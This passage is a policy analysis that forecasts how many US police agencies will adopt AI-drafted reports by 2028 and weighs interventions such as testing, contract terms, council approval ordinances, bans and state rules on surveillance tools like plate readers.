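The middle of this range, 3 to 4 percent a year, is a rough figure because the sources count agencies in different ways. The base rate is also biased upward because all four tools spread widely. Diffusion research has a similar problem, since most studies examine policies that many states adopted. Karch and colleagues, whom Mallinson and Jansa cite, call this "pro-innovation bias." Predictive policing belongs among the comparison tools because it reached a quarter of large agencies and then mostly disappeared. Stun guns would be another good comparison, because they came from the company that is now Axon and the Bureau of Justice Statistics reported how many local departments authorized them in 2000, 2007 and 2013.

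Funding, vendors and network effects are all reasons to adjust a forecast, and vendors are the strongest reason to go above the base rate. Axon is the largest seller of body-worn cameras to American police, EFF notes, so many departments already have the recordings that Draft One needs and a contract to which they can add it. Axon also sells its AI products together as the AI Era Plan. According to Morningstar's *The maker of Taser stun guns says it's becoming an AI company*, Axon credited the plan with $750 million, about a tenth, of its $7.4 billion in bookings in 2025. A booking is a customer's commitment to pay, though, and doesn't show that officers use the product.

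There is also demand for AI report-writing tools. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes Michigan departments considering Draft One because they are short of staff. A survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists found that 62 percent of officers spend more than two hours a day on reports.

Evidence that Draft One saves time is much weaker than Axon's claim that it cuts report-writing time in half. *No Man's Hand* (2024) describes a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized department, in which AI help did not significantly change how long reports took. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the officers still felt more efficient. Barter, one of the researchers, thinks that checking drafts and entering other data used up the time saved, but that the work felt faster because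 it took less thought. Axon replied that its figures come from the experiences of many agencies. Language models have improved a great deal since the trial, so newer versions may save time.

How officers feel about a tool may matter more for forecasting its adoption than trial results do. Predictive policing began to spread before it had been tested in any trial, and Plainfield dropped it for lack of use. Agencies could keep a tool for years despite poor results if officers like it.

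Funding and network effects add little to a forecast for AI-written police reports. There doesn't seem to be a grant program for them like the federal one that helped pay for body-worn cameras, though agencies may be able to use general grants. Unlike plate reader searches, report drafts don't improve when a neighboring town uses the same software.

Together, these adjustments suggest a hazard of about 5 percent a year. Most of the increase over the base rate accounts for vendors, and a small part is there because the base rate had already subtracted the agencies that left.

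Forecasts should allow for agencies that try a tool and then drop it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to keep Draft One after a three-month trial. Many public AI projects never get past the pilot stage. At the San Francisco meeting, a Microsoft participant shared a figure that 57 percent of public agencies worldwide had several AI pilots running, but only 12 percent had moved them into regular use.

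Errors in AI-drafted reports could lead more agencies to stop using the software. Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025) gives the example of an officer who shouts "drop the gun," which might lead the software to infer that the suspect was armed. In experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, described by the Federation of American Scientists, experienced officers who edited flawed reports missed many errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI drafts and were taking part in a university exercise, so they may do better on real cases.

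Prosecutors could end the tool's use in many agencies at once. If a county prosecutor refuses AI-drafted reports, every department in the county has a reason to stop using them, whatever its officers think. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, warned police that AI had put an officer who was never at the scene into an otherwise excellent report. Defense lawyers could raise such a mistake whenever the officer who signed the report testifies. The Wayne County prosecutor in Michigan has also urged caution. State laws have been milder so far. California and Utah require police to disclose when AI helped write a report, according to Stateline.

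The estimate that 5 percent of agencies drop the tool each year is a guess, because there is no record of how often they do. It is well above the rate for plate readers before the backlash, because trials are easy to end, and well below the rate during the backlash.

The forecast also needs a starting point, which is uncertain. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* says more than 500 agencies went live on its Axon Assistant within months of launch. That is about 3 percent of the roughly 14,900 local police departments and sheriffs' offices in the United States. But the assistant also translates conversations and answers policy questions, so some of those agencies may not use it for reports, and some may be outside the country. Other agencies use Draft One without the assistant or buy from another company. A starting share of 7 percent at the end of 2026 allows for these and for growth during the year.

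| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agencies using it at the end of 2026 | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Yearly hazard | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Yearly dropping rate | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| **Share using it at the end of 2028** | **6%** | **15%** | **30%** |

The central forecast is that 15 percent of local police departments and sheriffs' offices, about 2,200 agencies, will allow AI-drafted reports at the end of 2028. The share would reach 6 or 30 percent only if all three inputs pushed it in the same direction. But events outside the model, such as a court ruling against these reports, could also upset the forecast, so an 80 percent chance that the true share falls between 6 and 30 percent is reasonable.

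Mastrofski and Fridell could measure the speed of nine police innovations, which took a median of ten years to go from 10 to 50 percent of agencies. On a logistic curve at that pace, AI-written reports would go from 7 percent to about 10 percent in two years. At the pace of community policing, the fastest of the nine, they would reach 15 percent. The central forecast therefore assumes that this software will spread as fast as the fastest of those innovations. That is plausible for an add-on to equipment that departments already own, but the forecast is more likely to be too high than too low.

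With the same inputs, use would eventually settle at 50 percent. That figure deserves almost no confidence, because it would be 71 percent if the dropping rate were 2 percent and 33 percent if it were 10 percent.

To score a forecast, the forecaster should decide in advance what evidence will settle the question. The obvious choice is the federal LEMAS survey, run by the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The latest round was the *2024 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) Survey* (2024), and if the bureau keeps to its recent four-year schedule, the next will cover 2028. But the survey would have to ask about AI-drafted reports in terms that match the forecast's definition, and its results could take years to appear. A survey of 400 randomly chosen agencies in early 2029 would estimate adoption to within about four percentage points if most of them replied.

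The forecast should also have to beat two simpler ones. One assumes no change, which keeps the share at 7 percent. The other uses the unadjusted base rate of 3.5 percent a year, with no separate allowance for exits, and gives 13 percent. The adjustments for vendors and exits will have helped if the true figure is 16 percent, but the unadjusted base rate will have been more accurate if it is 10 percent.

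Testing this method takes more than one forecast, because a poor forecaster can get lucky once. If someone forecasts adoption of twenty police tools this way and gives an 80 percent range for each, about sixteen of the true figures should fall inside the ranges. If only ten do, the ranges are too narrow. The test is better if the tools differ in price, vendor and how controversial they are, because a single national backlash could throw off the forecasts for similar tools all at once.

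## Where could an intervention change the course of adoption?

Each mechanism that spreads surveillance tools is also a possible place to intervene. Independent testing gives agencies evidence to learn from, and professional standards give them better examples to copy. Contract rules limit what vendors can do, while grant conditions and data-sharing limits affect what other governments supply. Some of the steepest recent drops in plate reader use followed state decisions about funding and roads, though a national backlash was under way at the time. City laws that require a council vote have more often changed the terms on which police use surveillance tools than kept the tools out.

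### Testing and professional standards

ITIF, a technology policy think tank that opposes bans, recommends in *New Report Presents 12-Point Plan for Adopting Police Technologies* that the Justice Department test tools that may be biased and that police departments run pilot studies. In March 2024, the White House budget office required federal agencies to test predictive policing and similar systems independently, under realistic conditions. As Thomas notes, the policy didn't cover state and local police, who do most of the country's policing. The Trump administration replaced it in 2025.

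Publishing test results may not be enough to change what police agencies use. Chicago kept its list of high-risk people for three years after an evaluation found no benefit to those on it. Requiring tests before purchase would probably matter more, because a chief couldn't sign a contract without them. Tests could also speed adoption of tools that have improved, such as facial recognition.

Shared tests would at least save agencies from repeating each other's work. At the National Policing Institute's April meeting in San Francisco, a participant described an agency that had checked the data behind a vendor's success claims and found a fundamental flaw in the method. The institute notes that one agency's failure does not keep the next agency from failing in the same way.

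Professional standards work through emulation. If agencies copy whatever seems normal, a respected model policy could change what they copy. The institute wants people who work in policing to write a voluntary national strategy for adopting AI. Parts of such a strategy exist. In 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice published a five-phase guide for choosing and monitoring tools, and Georgia requires state agencies to rate each AI use as low, medium or high risk before going ahead. But the institute knows of no American police agency with a proven accountability system that others could copy.

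It also argues that agencies that adopt AI without preparing are the most likely to lose it. The plate reader cancellations only partly support this. Tempe shut off its cameras even though its own audits had found no misuse. A department that prepares can prevent its own scandals but still lose the technology because of a scandal at another department.

### Contracts, grants and data sharing

The National Policing Institute recommends training procurement staff first, because agencies settle data rights and performance standards when they sign a contract. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office keeps ownership of its data and writes performance milestones into every vendor contract. It also has a technology team of about 80 people, which few agencies could afford.

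Small agencies could copy standard contract clauses. ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026) offers language on how long police keep plate data, who can search it, and which watch lists the cameras check. The ACLU would prefer that towns have no plate readers and offers these terms as a fallback. It also says that many departments use Flock simply because others in their region do, and that some may accept a system confined to their own town. It doesn't count these departments, but if imitation is that common, a different regional norm could, without a ban, change what departments adopt.

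Storage limits directly weaken the network effect. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate data unconnected to a crime within three minutes. A camera there can still alert an officer when a stolen car passes, but nobody can look up where an ordinary car was last week. Neighboring agencies therefore have little to gain from one another's records.

Limits on sharing are harder to enforce. A 2015 California law bars police from giving license plate data to out-of-state agencies. In October 2025, the state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for allegedly sharing data with federal authorities and police in more than two dozen other states, KPBS (2025) reports. Mountain View police learned only through an audit that federal agencies could access their data, according to Local News Matters. In New York, Syracuse police accidentally shared their data nationally, and other agencies'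 searches included it 4.4 million times in a year.

A state could regulate vendors' default settings. If every new system started with outside data sharing turned off, a department would have to turn it on deliberately and could not share data through carelessness alone. Enforcement would also be simpler because the state would check a few companies instead of hundreds of police departments.

Grant conditions have been tried less than grant cuts. In January 2024, seven members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure that recipients wouldn't use the systems in discriminatory ways. Such a rule could once have made a real difference, since federal money paid for most of Los Angeles's LASER program. ITIF also wants to attach conditions to grants, namely minimum cybersecurity standards, but it proposes a new grant competition for police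 technology as well. Its plan could increase adoption overall, because many agencies would accept a security requirement to get the money.

### Council approval before purchase

In 2016, Santa Clara County, California, passed the first local law requiring elected officials to approve surveillance technology. Most later laws draw on a model from the ACLU, which calls them "Community Control Over Police Surveillance" (CCOPS) ordinances. Under the ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024), a department that wants to fund, buy or use a tool must first publish an impact report, which describes the tool and its likely effects, and a use policy, which sets rules for it. The council can ask for changes, and police can't use the tool until the council approves both documents. The department then reports on the tool every year.

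Local surveillance laws apply in few places. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, counted 14, and the ACLU of Georgia counts 26, covering nearly 18 million people, or about 5 percent of the country. If the ACLU's count includes New York City, as Fidler's did, nearly half of those people live there, where the council can require reports but can't reject a tool.

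Fidler found that seven of the 14 places were actively overseeing police surveillance an average of 2.5 years after passing their laws. Four were inactive, two had laws too new to judge, and Fidler couldn't verify the last one. The inactive places tended to be smaller, and their police may not have proposed anything to review. Of the seven active places, four had approved a tool or a policy for one, and three had so far only collected reports.

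The process has taken San Francisco years of work. Its 2019 law covers most city departments, and the city adopted its first use policy two years later. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found 53 approved policies by August 2024. But 31 tools that the city already had in 2019 still lacked one, and 22 of those belonged to the police. The law lets departments keep using older tools until the Board of Supervisors decides, so they lose nothing by delaying.

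San Francisco gave the program no extra money and assigned one full-time employee to run it. That person had to put a device that anonymously counts park visitors through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. The auditors contrast this with San Jose, which has four full-time privacy employees and one part-time. San Jose sorts proposals by risk and sends only the high-risk ones to its council. Doing the same would save time in San Francisco, but it would also give the staff who rate the risks much of the power that the ordinance was meant to give elected officials.

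San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) describes the first major decision under it, which allowed cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights despite objections from privacy activists. That review took eight months, and by January 2024 it was the only one the city had finished, the San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reports. At that pace, reviewing the police department's 54 tools one at a time would have taken 36 years. The council loosened the law and postponed the deadline for a full list of the city's technologies until 2026. But it kept its Privacy Advisory Board's 90-day review period for each tool, which the mayor's office had wanted to cut to 60 days, according to KPBS (2024).

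The council then considered all 54 police tools on December 9, 2025. It approved the plate reader policies 5–3 (Figueroa, 2025, *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network*). Tamrat reports that it approved the continued use of every tool after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, an average of less than seven minutes per tool.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) recommended approving the city's use of Flock if the city completed a list of changes, although news reports said the board had told the city to stop using it. A council committee voted unanimously not to follow the board, but the advice had some effect. Police agreed to accept or consider most of the changes, and the council agreed to reconsider the system's funding, about $2 million a year, after an annual review, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued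 license plate reader use* (2025). Less than a year later, the council voted to cancel the contract.

In Oakland, the privacy commission once recommended barring police from using plate readers for two years, largely because the department hadn't done the audits and annual reports the rules required. In October 2025, the commission voted 4–2 against a Flock contract, and a council committee then split 2–2, Piedmont Exedra reports. The full council approved the contract 7–1 in December. The contract added 40 cameras to a network of about 300, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. But Kurrant's *Oakland approves $2.25 million contract for citywide AI-powered cameras* reports that the council also required police to seek bids from other vendors within two years.

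Pandey and Saxena (2026) offer an explanation for such results in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. They analyzed 22 documents from three public AI programs, including Oakland's surveillance ordinance, and argue that agencies record public input in forms that fit their procedures, such as attendance counts and coded comments. These forms easily accommodate a request to change a storage period, but not a demand to reject the tool entirely. They treat Oakland as a partial exception. Three programs chosen for their differences can't show how common the pattern is, but San Diego fits it. Police there accepted many of the board's detailed changes, while residents who wanted no plate readers won no concessions that day.

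The law may have a large effect even when a council approves nearly every proposal, because police may drop a weak proposal before submitting it or fix it to get it through. Fidler found that Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, California, had all required revisions to use policies. A count of withdrawn and revised proposals would measure the law's effect better than a count of votes, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

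Approval laws may even help police adopt tools. A participant at the San Francisco meeting, from a city with a lot of skepticism about AI, said that working with the privacy commission and the council made the technology "not as scary." That is a success if the goal is well-informed adoption, but it may give people who want less surveillance a reason to doubt these laws.

Emergency exceptions are another weak point. San Francisco lets police use an unapproved tool when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but they must stop within seven days and report within 60. Auditors found six such reports, two of them late. Detroit's ordinance doesn't define an emergency and lets police handle the matter with the council in private, according to BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology, but is it enough*.

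### Bans and their reversals

San Francisco's 2019 law also made it the first American city to ban its departments from using facial recognition. *Smart Cities* (2023) lists Boston and Virginia among the other governments that restricted it. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, and New Orleans banned both technologies that December.

Several governments soon loosened their rules. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission, and in 2022 the legislature gave that permission, with conditions. Also in 2022, New Orleans let its police use facial recognition for serious crimes. In March 2024, San Francisco voters exempted police drones in vehicle pursuits from the city's rules, including any facial recognition run on the video. The same measure lets police install public cameras with only the chief's approval and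 use a new tool for a year before proposing a policy for it.

San Francisco's ban was also limited. It forbids using facial recognition but allows departments to buy products that include it. State law limits a city's power over its district attorney and sheriff, and auditors listed facial recognition software among both offices' exempt tools.

Concern about crime probably drove much of this loosening, as it did some states' reversals on pretrial risk tools. Bans on predictive policing faced less pressure because many departments were dropping the software anyway. Bans are easiest to keep when police have little interest in the tool, but those bans also have the least effect.

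Rules can still give opponents grounds to challenge police use of these tools. When records showed that a Seattle detective had used Clearview AI without the review the city's ordinance required, the controversy helped lead King County to ban government use of facial recognition in 2021.

### State and European rules

On August 31, 2026, Florida's transportation department barred plate readers of every brand from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said days earlier that the cameras violated people's privacy. The Record reports that several sheriffs then ended their Flock contracts, and many of them stopped using the cameras everywhere. The Institute for Justice attributes cancellations in Panama City and Live Oak to the state's decision.

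The rule thus had effects beyond what it required. One reason may be that state highways carry much of the traffic police want to track, so a network without them finds fewer cars. Another is political, since a Republican sheriff has little need to justify dropping cameras that a Republican governor has condemned. But Florida's cancellations came during the peak month of the national wave of cancellations, so some of these agencies would probably have canceled without the rule. Fort Myers Beach, for instance, canceled that September on its town manager's recommendation.

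The European Union has gone further on live facial recognition. Since February 2025, its AI Act has barred police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, stopping an imminent attack, or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. Even for these purposes, a member country must first pass a law allowing the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each deployment in advance. In most of the United States, by contrast, police can use the technology unless someone acts to stop them.

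The act's limits on predictive policing are looser. Thomas reports that it restricts predictions about individuals based on their traits but not forecasts of where crime will occur, so European police could still buy software like PredPol. It also exempts national security.

### Do the rules themselves spread?

Approval ordinances show some signs of diffusion. Fidler found that ten of the 14 laws included the ACLU model's provision on equipment from federal programs, and eight gave residents some right to sue. But the cities didn't copy everything. Only three banned vendor agreements that require police to keep a tool secret, and two more required such agreements to be public.

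The similarities don't show that one city influenced another, because all 14 could have drawn directly on the same ACLU model. In the Bay Area, Brian Hofer, who now runs Secure Justice, helped write five of the ordinances. His involvement could have made neighboring cities appear to follow one another, as a shared salesperson's could. But the first ordinances gave him an example to show other councils, and that influence would count as diffusion.

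The spread of approval laws has also slowed. Nearly two dozen places had one by early 2022, so if the current count of 26 is up to date, only a few have been added since. Many more governments have canceled plate readers than have passed an approval law. Some cancellations may lead to similar rules. When El Paso shut down its cameras, its council also barred officials from installing more without its approval. El Lago, Texas, began drafting a ban.

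The Texas funding order and Florida's highway rule came within days of each other. Florida could have followed Texas, or both governors could have been reacting to the same news about police misuse. A bill that copied another state's wording, or a legislator who cited that state in a hearing, would be better evidence of influence than the timing.

### Timing and displacement

Early action is easier. In 2014, Oakland's council confined a planned citywide surveillance hub to the port and airport before the city had finished building it, so police did not lose a tool they already relied on. San Francisco's law came later, and 31 older tools stayed in place without review. Courts are slower still. Fidler notes that federal courts took more than ten years to rule consistently that police need a warrant to use devices that imitate cell towers, and by then the devices were widespread.

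The network effect also makes late intervention harder. But the 2026 cancellations show that it can still work, at least when a scandal makes people angry enough. Waiting for a scandal is unreliable because nobody can control when one will happen.

Rules can also move demand elsewhere. The Texas order named Flock, and the ACLU warns that Axon and Motorola Solutions are building similar businesses. Florida's rule covers every brand but only on state highways, so police there could move cameras to local roads or rely on private ones. Researchers could compare the two states. If Texas agencies that lost Flock cameras buy plate readers from Flock's rivals more often than Florida agencies do, the order will have redirected adoption more than it reduced it.

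Most local surveillance laws don't cover private owners, though the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing* reports that Portland, Oregon, and New York City have rules for private facial recognition. This gap matters for plate readers because police can use cameras that neighborhood groups paid for, as Oakland's contract allows. A limit on searching the data would cover those cameras, but a limit on police purchases would not.

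### Speed, limits or local choice

Supporters of faster adoption and supporters of firm limits disagree partly about where the harm comes from. ITIF treats most problems as misuse that rules and training can fix, and it argues that bans leave crimes unsolved. It also wants more technology funding for federal law enforcement and more voluntary programs for sharing doorbell footage. The National Policing Institute advises agencies to prepare before they buy and to start with low-risk uses such as scheduling. It reports that a labor union in one agency had planned to resist AI but stopped objecting once the tools cut its members' paperwork.

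The ACLU and the Institute for Justice object to the database itself, which would still record where people drove even if officers were better trained. The Institute for Justice wants police to get a warrant before searching it, and has sued San Jose and Norfolk, Virginia, to require one. San Francisco's auditors admired San Jose's oversight, in which privacy staff check access logs and accuracy every year, but those checks don't satisfy the demand that a judge approve searches first.

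Under a warrant requirement, agencies could still buy cameras, but the shared records would be slower to use. This would probably reduce adoption more among agencies that want the network than among those that want stolen-car alerts. That outcome would fit the ACLU's fallback position better than its main one.

Approval ordinances serve a different aim, which is to have local officials decide whether police can use a tool. By that standard, Oakland's 7–1 vote for Flock and Englewood's refusal of both Flock and Axon are equally good outcomes. Critics on both sides can fairly complain, since a council can approve a tool that invades residents' privacy or reject one that would have solved crimes.

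A town council can decide whether to have cameras, but its residents also drive through other towns, which decide who can see the records made there. Austin's police can still get some plate data from state cameras that the city never approved. Florida's rule overrides local choice in the other direction by keeping cameras off highways even in towns that want them. Towns can keep making decisions about the cameras they pay for, but limits on sharing have to come from a government whose rules bind every agency in the network, or from the company that runs the network.
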